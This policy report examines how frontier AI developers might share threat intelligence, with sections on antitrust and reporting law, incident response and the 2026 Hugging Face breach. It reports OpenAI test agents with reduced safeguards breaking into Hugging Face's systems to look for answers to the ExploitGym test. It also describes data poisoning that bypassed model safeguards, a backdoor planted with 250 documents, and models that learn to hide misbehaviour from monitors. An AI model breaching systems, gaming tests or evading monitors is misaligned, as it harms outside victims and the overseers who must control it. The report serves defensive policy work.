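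There is also a reasonable case that the companies are mainly protecting their market. In April, Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that the companies classed the activity as a breach of contract because its purpose was to train competing models. Developers distil their own models all the time, and academics who distil them for research usually meet no objection as long as they don't compete. The campaigns Anthropic described mostly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, which are what customers pay for. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it already favoured. China rejects the whole framing and has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models, according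 to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

The agencies and Toner also disagree about how much distillation matters. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be even the main reason they keep up, and says public information doesn't settle how large a part it plays. The agencies may have evidence that they can't publish, but their published warning contains an error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. Errors like this in a widely circulated warning are a reason for recipients to check before they act.

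The dispute matters less than it seems to for sharing the traces themselves. The same network of fraudulent accounts can serve a distiller and later a hacker, so closing it helps against both. Toner recommends sharing threat intelligence for roughly this reason, and warns against narrower measures that would draw effort away from break-ins and disloyal staff. Agreements between competitors on which customers to refuse are harder to defend, and they are also where antitrust law becomes a constraint. Shared indicators can do little about the purchase of other people's conversations with a model, a method Martindale singles out as elusive, because the buyer never opens an account that a developer could detect.

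### What a warning is worth

Suppose an attacker tries to break into five companies in turn. Each company has a 0.3 chance of detecting and stopping the attempt, and otherwise it succeeds. If the companies share nothing, the attacker can expect 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 break-ins.

Now let every detection reach the other companies at once, and let a warned company always be safe. The first company still suffers a break-in with probability 0.7. The second does so only if neither it nor the first detects the attacker, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The third needs three misses in a row, and so on. The expected number is

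0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ = 1.94.

Instant sharing prevents about 1.56 of 3.5 break-ins, even though no company has become better at detection. The results below come from changing one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Expected break-ins |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 3.50 |
| Instant warning, always effective | 1.94 |
| Warning arrives too late for the next company | 2.47 |
| Warning arrives too late for the next two companies | 2.93 |
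| Instant warning, but each receiver has an even chance of ignoring it | 2.72 |
| Attacker hits all five at once | 3.50 |

If an attacker moves to a new company each week, a warning that spends eight days in legal review arrives too late for one company and loses about a third of its benefit. If the review takes fifteen days, the warning arrives too late for two companies and loses nearly two thirds of its benefit.

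False alarms explain why a developer would ignore a warning it receives. Suppose a developer has a million customer accounts, 200 of which belong to distillers. A shared rule flags 90 per cent of the distillers' accounts and one in a thousand of the honest ones. That is 180 distillers' accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so roughly 85 per cent of the alarms are wrong. A security team that has worked through a few rules like this will give the next one low priority.

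Checking warnings before they go out reduces false alarms but takes time. In the table, a warning that everyone trusts but arrives one company too late (2.47) does better than an instant warning that receivers ignore half the time (2.72). If checking takes long enough to miss a second company (2.93), the quick, unreliable warning is better. An exchange can't decide how carefully to check until it knows how fast attackers move from one developer to the next, which nobody has published either.

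The calculation understates the benefit of sharing because it counts break-ins but ignores how long they last. When an attacker hits all five companies on the same night, a warning from one comes too late to prevent the break-ins, but it can still prompt the other four to look for an intruder who might otherwise stay for years. The calculation also assumes that the companies' chances of detection are independent, which overstates the benefit. Companies that use the same detection software will tend to miss the same attacks, so they will have less to share.

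### Why members hold back

In the five-company example, sending warnings does not make the sender any safer. If the attacker picks the order at random and every company shares, each faces a 39 per cent chance of a break-in. If one company keeps reading warnings but stops sending them, its own chance stays at 39 per cent, while the other four together suffer 0.22 more break-ins on average. This free-riding can happen without bad faith, for example when the analyst who would have written the warning has more urgent work.

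Fear of what a warning might reveal also discourages sharing. *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* (2017) describes members who join a sharing community but contribute too little to benefit others because they see sharing as risky. According to Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*, US inspectors general found that competitive and legal concerns have discouraged private companies from sharing. The shared database could also be stolen, which is another reason for caution.

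Some sharing groups require members to contribute in return for access. This discourages free-riding but excludes anyone with little to offer. How well it works also depends on what counts as a contribution. *Beyond Free Riding* (2017) reports that most assessments measure volume and argues that quality should count too. A member can satisfy a volume rule by sending a million stale addresses, which is worse than sending nothing because somebody has to sort them. A better measure would be how many times other members found and confirmed an indicator in their own logs, which can be taken from STIX sighting records.

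If one developer in a group of six never shares threat intelligence, the other five will notice within months, provided that somebody records what each one sends. This is an advantage over a group of a thousand, where nobody notices which members share nothing.

### The record of existing exchanges

There is little good evidence on how well ISACs work. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) describes research on the effectiveness of large sharing arrangements as extremely sparse. Most of the usable numbers come from open communities and from a US government exchange that ISACs can join. These are much bigger and looser than a group of six developers, so their figures are more useful for identifying what goes wrong than for predicting how well such a group would work.

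The need for sharing is well established. Bouwman and colleagues review earlier comparisons of threat data from many sources, including expensive commercial ones, and report that most items appear in only one source. Anti-phishing companies have missed many fake login pages aimed at their own customers while competitors were finding them.

In open communities, a few members contribute nearly all the information. *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats* (2022) examines a community of 1,908 organisations on MISP, a free platform for exchanging threat information. About 75 per cent had shared nothing with the whole group, though some may have shared privately in smaller circles. Bouwman and colleagues followed the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer effort against criminals exploiting the pandemic that more than 4,000 people and organisations joined.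 Of the 738 users in its group for exchanging indicators, 47 contributed any, and ten users made 90 per cent of the contributions.

The government exchange has the same weakness on a larger scale. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing automatically passes indicators between federal agencies, companies and others, and costs about $1 million a month. Its volume fell from 9.9 million items in 2021 to 0.8 million in 2022, and rose from 1.1 million in 2023 to 10.3 million in 2024. These swings reflect individual contributors more than any change in the number of attacks. The fall came when one federal agency stopped sharing, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The recovery came mainly from a single company, which supplied 89 per cent of the public collection in 2024. The number of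 participants dropped from 304 in 2020 to 105. Only 10 of the 135 participants the inspectors approached answered their questions, and those who answered found the service useful.

The number of indicators shared is in any case a poor measure of their value. Defense One (2022) reported that an earlier review by the same inspector general found that most of the exchange's indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them. A recipient who isn't told why an address was flagged has to guess whether to block it.

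Strict checking kept most legitimate sites off the coalition's blocklist but limited its speed and coverage. Administrators ran each suspicious web domain through VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of 84 automated scanners. A domain went straight onto the public blocklist if at least ten scanners had flagged it. In a sample of 250 listed domains, Bouwman and colleagues judged three to be legitimate. But a rule that requires ten existing detections will mostly admit threats that are already known. Only about 5 per cent of the domains that members contributed through the indicator group made the list, and other defences had acted first against 58 per cent of all listed domains. Members added most where they had information that general-purpose scanners lacked. For listed domains related to COVID-19, the threat that the coalition was founded to fight, other defences had acted first in only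 25 per cent of cases.

Attacks on models pose a similar but harder problem, because there is no panel of 84 scanners to check reports of jailbreaks or distillation traffic. An exchange among developers will have to judge warnings largely by who sent them. The coalition's administrators came to do this to some extent, lowering the threshold for companies they considered reliable after noticing that their rule was rejecting good data from them.

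## Antitrust, liability and reporting law

Before a security team can warn a competitor, lawyers usually have to clear the message. They check whether rivals may exchange the information, who could sue over it, and whether sending it obliges the company to notify a regulator. US law is more favorable to ordinary threat sharing than the public quarrel of autumn 2026 suggests, but it is poorly suited to attacks on models, and one of its main protections keeps expiring.

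### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Exchanging information can break the law even if nobody agrees on a price, because it can help rivals match each other's moves. Anyone harmed can sue for three times the loss, so a company that has satisfied the government may still face private lawsuits.

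Safety is a weaker defence to an antitrust claim than it may seem. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept this as a justification. One of the specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent the antitrust agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. This would matter a great deal for an agreement to hold back a product, but little for a warning about a stolen password, which leaves companies competing as before.

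Developers who exchange security information can accidentally raise subjects that antitrust law forbids them to discuss. If Developer A mentions that it will delay a model by two months to fix a jailbreak, Developer B learns that it doesn't need to hurry its own release. A can describe the jailbreak without giving the release date. Higher prices would make distillation less attractive, but each company has to set its prices independently. Plans for future capabilities are also sensitive, and the FMF agreement comes close to including them because it covers "capabilities of concern". Sharing a test result for an existing model is easier to defend than sharing a forecast of what the next model will do.

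In distillation cases, developers are most likely to run into antitrust trouble through a joint refusal to deal. If five developers receive the same evidence about a reseller and each decides for itself whether to close the reseller's accounts, they are making ordinary use of a warning. But if they agree not to serve the reseller, they have organised a boycott, and courts are especially hostile to boycotts by companies that together control something the target needs to stay in business. The reseller may also be innocent. An exchange can reduce the risk by sending evidence without recommending whom to cut off.

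### What the law already allows

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, issued a joint statement concluding that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical material such as indicators and defensive measures, not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. The statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

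The statement describes how the agencies intend to use their discretion. It does not bind private plaintiffs or state enforcers, though a judge may find it persuasive. A company that wants more certainty can describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In 2000, the department used such a letter to clear an electricity industry plan for exchanging cybersecurity information.

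The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection because it is a statute. Companies do not violate antitrust law when, for a cybersecurity purpose, they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. Because the exemption covers help as well as information sharing, it is useful for a shared response team. Courts must also dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules. Material that a company gives the federal government keeps its trade secret protection and is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

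To qualify for these protections, a company must, before sharing, remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act does not protect price-fixing, boycotts, or the exchange of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

The Act is in force at the start of December 2026, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. It was written to last ten years and first lapsed on 30 September 2025. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it lapsed again early in 2026 before Congress extended it to 30 September, and a stopgap budget then extended it into December. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035. As of early November, the Senate had not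 begun debating its own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Sharing would remain legal if the Act lapsed. The 2014 statement would still apply, and information that companies shared while the Act was in force would stay protected. The Act would not protect new warnings, however, and a cautious legal department might hold them back until Congress acted. An exchange among developers therefore needs a contract that does not depend on the Act.

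### Attacks that the 2015 Act may not cover

The Act clearly covers an intruder who steals a password and copies model weights. It is less clear whether the Act covers data poisoning. *AI Integrity* describes a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. The paper also cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which just 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of very different sizes.

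Under the Act, a cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. A poisoned model fits the last part well, since its weights are information and someone has corrupted them. It is less clear that the effort was "unauthorised". The attacker posted text where anyone may post, and the developer's own software collected it, so a plaintiff could argue that nobody broke into anything. The better reading seems to be that the Act covers poisoning, because the attacker had no permission to corrupt the model, but a company that relied on this reading would be taking a risk that a bank sharing a malicious address does not take.

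It is also unclear whether the Act covers information about jailbreaks. The Act protects information about ways to defeat a security control, meaning a control that guards a system or its information, but a safeguard that stops a model from explaining how to make a poison mainly protects people outside the system. Information about distillation may not be covered either, because the Act excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. A campaign that used fraudulent accounts and stolen payment cards would fall outside that exclusion, but a business customer who registered openly and trained a rival model might have committed only a breach of contract.

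MeriTalk reports that the House defence bill would add a definition of AI to the Act. A definition alone may not remove these doubts, because they concern the words that describe threats and controls. An explicit safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from liability, could list data poisoning, jailbreaks and distillation among the threats that companies may discuss.

### The waiver dispute of 2026

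On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow development of its most capable models. He wrote that for companies to coordinate, the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was concerned that the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

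On the same day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told a briefing in Washington that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared this work to the way airlines help each other with safety (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit).

Much of this disagreement comes from people discussing different conduct. Lehane was defending work on safety, while Amodei wanted to be able to coordinate a slower pace of development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a slowdown could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing statutory safe harbours give only partial protection. Companies can exchange indicators without raising that concern.

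The Justice Department was more open to discussion than the FTC chairman. Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet with the developers and said none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

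Most antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its panel about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Only one of the seven replies it quotes is open to an exemption, and several recommend guidance or business review letters. One respondent warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The replies are anonymous and the Chamber doesn't say how many people responded, so they show some of the arguments experts make but are a poor measure of how widely each view is held.

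A piece in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, takes the opposing view that antitrust fears are a central factor keeping developers from working together on these risks. The public record supports this only in part. All six FMF members signed their sharing agreement without an antitrust exemption, and OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a contract to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). But a company lawyer can stop a warning without contacting the Justice Department, so the lack of requests for meetings is weak evidence of how many warnings were never sent.

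Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already proposed a bill in July that would let companies share threat information and help each other with listed AI security risks, including theft and distillation by foreign adversaries. According to a summary from Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), price-fixing and boycotts would stay illegal, and companies would have to prove they qualified and notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. Advance notice suits a planned delay to a model, but it would work poorly during an attack if "coordinated action" included several companies blocking the same intruder overnight.

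The version offered in the House, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, has one antitrust exemption for exchanging security information and another for coordinating strategies that reduce the risks through delay. Lawmakers could pass only the first. That would remove the threat of private lawsuits over warnings, which agency guidance can't do, and leave the harder argument about a joint slowdown for a separate vote. Neither exemption would bind European competition authorities, which apply their own rules to agreements that affect their markets.

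### How a warning can start a reporting deadline

Reporting deadlines often run from when a company discovers an incident, and a competitor's warning can lead it to discover one sooner. Suppose Developer A tells Developer B about an intruder's login key, and B finds the key in its own logs on Monday. B does not yet know what the intruder reached, but its lawyers have to decide whether the reporting period has begun. A warning can also show when the sender knew about an incident. If A sends a warning on Tuesday that describes a theft of weights, it can hardly tell a regulator that it discovered the theft a week later.

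Companies that send or receive a warning can lower their legal exposure by writing less or waiting longer, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants sharing kept separate from reporting to authorities. But complete separation would go too far, because a company could then keep a serious incident from the authorities by discussing it only with competitors. A better rule would start the reporting deadline when a company's own investigation gives it good reason to believe a reportable incident has happened. Sending or receiving a warning would not be enough to start it.

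The laws and proposals differ widely in what they make reportable and how fast.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
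| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | Companies that sign it | Serious incidents, in four classes | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
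| Australia's proposal of 10 November 2026 | "Frontier AI" companies operating there, threshold undecided | Incidents, not yet defined | "Rapidly", with no number of days |

California and the EU define reportable incidents differently, so a developer may have to report the same theft under one regime but not the other. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, the incident that most concerns security teams, and nobody is hurt. In California, the developer would probably have nothing to report, because theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under the EU code, a signatory would have five days to report it, because the code expressly counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach.

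The EU code also sensibly allows for incomplete knowledge of an incident. A developer sends a short first report, updates it at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This meets the FMF's objection to deadlines that require a finished investigation.

Australia's government has decided few details of its plan for a new regulator, independent evaluation of models and significant penalties, which Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes. The plan came after one of OpenAI's agents entered a government health website in June and OpenAI took until September to tell the government. That delay is a good argument for a compulsory reporting deadline. Piper Alderman also notes that the announcement leaves out the "limited use" protections a parliamentary committee had recommended,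 which would restrict how authorities could use a company's voluntary disclosures against it in enforcement. The government has separately accepted a recommendation to explore similar protections, which would help most with near-misses that a company could otherwise keep quiet.

US rules may change again soon. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report acute national security risks within 72 hours, according to *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). A broader House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would create federal incident reporting. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A revised outline of 19 November would instead generally preserve state laws that are at least as protective, according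 to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). The revision would set a national minimum but leave developers with several reporting deadlines for one incident.

### Trade secrets, privilege and customer privacy

A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. The 2015 Act preserves that protection when a company shares information with the federal government. When companies share with each other, they need a contract, such as the FMF agreement, to preserve it.

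Companies often have their lawyers hire the forensic investigators, hoping that legal privilege will keep the report out of court. Giving that report to a competitor may waive the privilege. Developers can avoid this by having the security team write a separate technical note that gives the facts others need, such as the intruder's tools and addresses, and leaves out any assessment of fault.

Customer privacy limits sharing even when everyone wants to help. The 2015 Act is no defence against a claim under European privacy law. When a paraphrase of a customer's prompt is not enough, as with a jailbreak, analysts can recreate the prompt with invented details.

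Under the US rules in force at the start of December 2026, a cautious developer could sort its information like this:

| Treatment | Information | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share freely | Attackers' addresses, fingerprints of malicious files, fake login pages | Remove personal data unrelated to the threat |
| Share freely | Software flaws that the maker has already repaired | Leave out which customers were exposed |
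| Share with safeguards | Jailbreaks and examples of poisoned data | Contract limiting access and use |
| Share with safeguards | Patterns in suspected distillation accounts | No customer names; each company decides alone whom to cut off |
| Share with safeguards | Dangerous abilities found in an existing model | Safety and security staff only; no product plans |
| Share with safeguards | Findings from a break-in | Technical facts, separate from the lawyers' report |
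| Do not share | Prices, costs, customer lists, release dates and plans for future models | Competitors could use them to coordinate |
| Do not share | Conversations of customers unconnected to an attack | Privacy duties, with no security benefit |
| Do not agree | Joint refusals to serve a customer or reseller | Risk of an illegal boycott |

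## Responding together to an incident

During an incident, a developer must decide in hours what its lawyers and executives would normally discuss for weeks. It makes most of these decisions alone, because only its own staff can see and control its systems. Outsiders can save it time when it has to find, persuade or wait for someone else.

A draft update of the US national cyber incident response plan (CISA, 2025) separates the affected organisation's own response from three kinds of outside help: protecting its systems (asset response), pursuing the attacker (threat response) and supplying intelligence. A body shared by AI developers would mostly help with asset response, because it couldn't arrest anyone and would know less about foreign states than an intelligence agency does.

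### A suspected theft of weights, step by step

Suppose that at nine on a Friday evening, monitoring software at Developer A raises an alarm. A server that holds an unreleased model has been sending encrypted data to a rented machine abroad since three in the afternoon. At 500 megabits a second, it has sent about 1.35 terabytes. The model's weights take up 2 terabytes. If the data is the weights, the thief has about two thirds of them and needs just under three hours to get the rest.

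**Detection.** Nobody outside A could have raised this alarm without standing access to A's network. A common body might have supplied the detection rule that triggered it, or a warning on Thursday about the rented machine. Most of the delay at this stage comes from ruling out innocent explanations. Researchers do copy large files between sites, and the engineer whose account started the transfer isn't answering her phone.

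**The first calls.** The night shift needs to reach someone with the authority to cut off the server, or a deputy if that person is unavailable. The next call should go to someone outside the company, and it should be made by telephone because the intruder may be reading A's email. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to build relationships with outside helpers before they need them, and a common body could build many of these relationships for all six developers. A hosting company may leave a message from an engineer it doesn't know in a queue until Monday, but a coordinator it already knows might persuade it to freeze the rented machine that night, while the only stolen copy is still on it. A's lawyers may want to hear what happened before anyone calls outside the company, partly because they worry that the call could start a reporting deadline.

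**Agreement on severity.** A's head of security wants to treat the transfer as a theft, but the head of research thinks it is a badly configured backup. The data is encrypted, so they can't settle this by looking at it. The answer affects A's legal duties and its customers' confidence, which makes the milder label tempting. Participants in a NIST workshop in May asked for consistent terms for classifying AI incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. A common scale, which A would still apply itself, would help most if it tied actions to what a team can observe. For example, any transfer larger than a tenth of a model could count as a possible theft until someone explains it.

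**Containment.** If A cuts the connection now, the intruder keeps an incomplete file that will not run properly as a model. But the intruder will know someone has noticed, and if the same group is inside Developer B, it may erase its traces there within minutes. A could slow the transfer instead. At a tenth of the speed, the remaining 0.65 terabytes would take about 29 hours, and the intruder might blame a busy network. The coordinator could use that time to have B and C search for the same group, so that all three companies can lock it out at the same time.

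Slowing the transfer risks A's weights, so A has to make the choice. A would probably be right to cut the connection, since it can't yet rule out a second route for the weights to get out. A coordinator who pressed A to wait would be protecting the other members by increasing the risk to A.

**Preserving evidence.** Only A's staff can save the server's memory and logs in time. The engineers want the server back for a training run that is already late, but the investigators want it left untouched. A common body could provide a standard list of what to keep and storage that A's administrators can't alter, which matters if one of them is a suspect.

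**Warning others.** A's first warning needs to include only the address of the rented machine, the hours of the transfer and the type of account involved, and doesn't have to mention weights. The other five members may guess that A sent it even if it doesn't carry A's name. Police sometimes ask a victim to keep quiet while they watch the attacker, and A's lawyers may welcome a reason to wait. The members could agree in advance to share technical traces within four hours unless the police object in writing.

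**Recovery.** Company A can rebuild its servers and replace its keys, but it cannot get a stolen copy back. If the thief got the whole model, other people may have to defend themselves against it. They would need to know what it can do without its safeguards, and A is the only company that can tell them. A will be reluctant to describe an unreleased model to competitors, so it could describe it only to the government and likely targets. The common body could then pass the other developers only what they need to protect themselves. Cloud companies could also watch for customers who run the stolen model.

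**Review.** A few weeks later, A writes down what happened and why the alarm took six hours. Outside investigators can ask questions that A's own staff would find awkward to ask, such as whether anyone had dismissed earlier alarms. A will want to decide which parts of this account the other members see, and it should settle that with the investigators before they start, when neither side knows what they will find.

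### The agencies' ten practices for control incidents

In a control incident, the developer's own agent causes the harm, so the developer may be investigating itself while an outside party investigates the break-in. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten October practices for these cases. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies mainly had in mind agents in training or testing, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The National Law Review groups the practices into five stages.

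| Stage | Practice | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Gives agents as little access as possible, limits their network connections and builds a fast way to stop them |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Scores severity, holds drills, opens a channel for outside reports and assesses risks before starting a run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watches the model, the software around it, the machines and the network |
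| Detect | 4. Protecting the monitors | Keeps agents away from monitors and logs, and tests the monitors by attacking them |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Saves weights, intermediate versions, test environments and logs, including actions that the controls blocked |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stops affected agents automatically, pauses similar ones and revokes credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuilds from trusted versions and checks that the new controls would have caught the incident |
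| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised and gives their responders timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Files any notices the law requires, then volunteers details of control incidents and near-misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Shares details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

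Some parts of incident response are easier with another developer's help. When investigators use AI to read an agent's records, the agencies recommend cross-checking the key facts with people and with models from a different family, since a related model may share the agent's faults. A developer that has only its own models would need access to a competitor's model and permission to show it confidential logs. A shared body could arrange the contracts in advance.

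Recovery is more complicated when an agent misbehaves during training than after an ordinary break-in. If the developer simply carries on, the training may reinforce the behaviour, but a clumsy correction may teach the model to hide it. The agencies therefore recommend recovery procedures that avoid both effects. Developers would benefit from comparing results, because a method that appears to work at one company may only have made the problem harder to see.

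Containing an incident often requires action by both the developer and the victim. Under Practice 6, the developer revokes credentials it controls, but as the Mitiga co-founder points out in TechRadar, the victim has to revoke any access the agent obtained in the victim's systems. He also objects that the recommended monitoring leaves out identity records. Without these records, which show what a deployed agent did with its accounts and access tokens, the developer has only part of the evidence.

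NIST regards the guidance as unfinished. More than 400 people attended its May workshop, and some warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to revise its general guide to incident response and may add a section on misuse and malfunction. ExecutiveGov reports that participants also said isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many services, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model can answer the same input differently each time.

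The White House has a separate, unpublished framework for overseeing advanced models. Sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) say it includes no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models. Company representatives saw the final version at a meeting in early August but were not allowed to scan or photograph it, so they have been working largely from memory.

### The SAFE draft

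The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed system for learning from incidents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the draft, and the Linux Foundation opened it for comment on 4 August in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Companies would report in confidence, and SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls, perhaps with ready-made tests and detection rules.

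Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report some near-misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
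| 72 hours | Notify customers if there is a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, subject to legal and security limits |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Under SAFE's test, intent doesn't affect whether an event is reportable, so a developer must report a qualifying event even if its agent believed it was in a simulation. This makes the test easier to apply in the first hours of an incident than the agencies' test, which depends on whether the agent acted without instructions.

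Members would preserve prompts and the agent's actions, tool use, identities and permissions. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, compares the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder and says SAFE follows NASA's aviation safety reporting system. The comparison mixes two institutions. NASA's system collects confidential written accounts, mostly of mistakes that did not end in an accident, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and uses the flight recorders. Developers may need both arrangements, but people report near-misses more freely if they don't expect an accident investigation to follow.

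Under the NASA system, a pilot who promptly reports an accidental breach of the rules can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. SAFE has no formal safe harbour, as Axios notes, and relies instead on the security industry's habit of sharing. Nvidia says it has met very little resistance, but most of the organisations it hears from don't train frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance behind SAFE when the draft appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

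### Hugging Face, July 2026

AI agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026, and the company caught and contained the attack. On 16 July it disclosed an "end to end" attack by an autonomous AI agent and said it had reported it to law enforcement. It did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents were OpenAI's. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had been testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards, and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym and expected to find them in Hugging Face's datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things"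 and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the discovery from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI found out it was responsible when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. It went public the next day.

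During that week, Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done but not where it came from, while OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them with the break-in. On 14 July, a common responder could have sent the traces to every developer that tests hacking agents and asked each to search its records and answer within a day. OpenAI might then have recognised its agents before Hugging Face published anything, and the police would have known they were not looking for a criminal gang.

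This would have worked only if Hugging Face had someone to report the incident to. Hugging Face does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose exchange is for members, so a common responder would have to accept reports from outsiders. The responder would also need honest answers from the developer at fault, and even a willing developer may search badly. After Hugging Face's public disclosure, every company testing such agents had a reason to check, but OpenAI still needed four more days.

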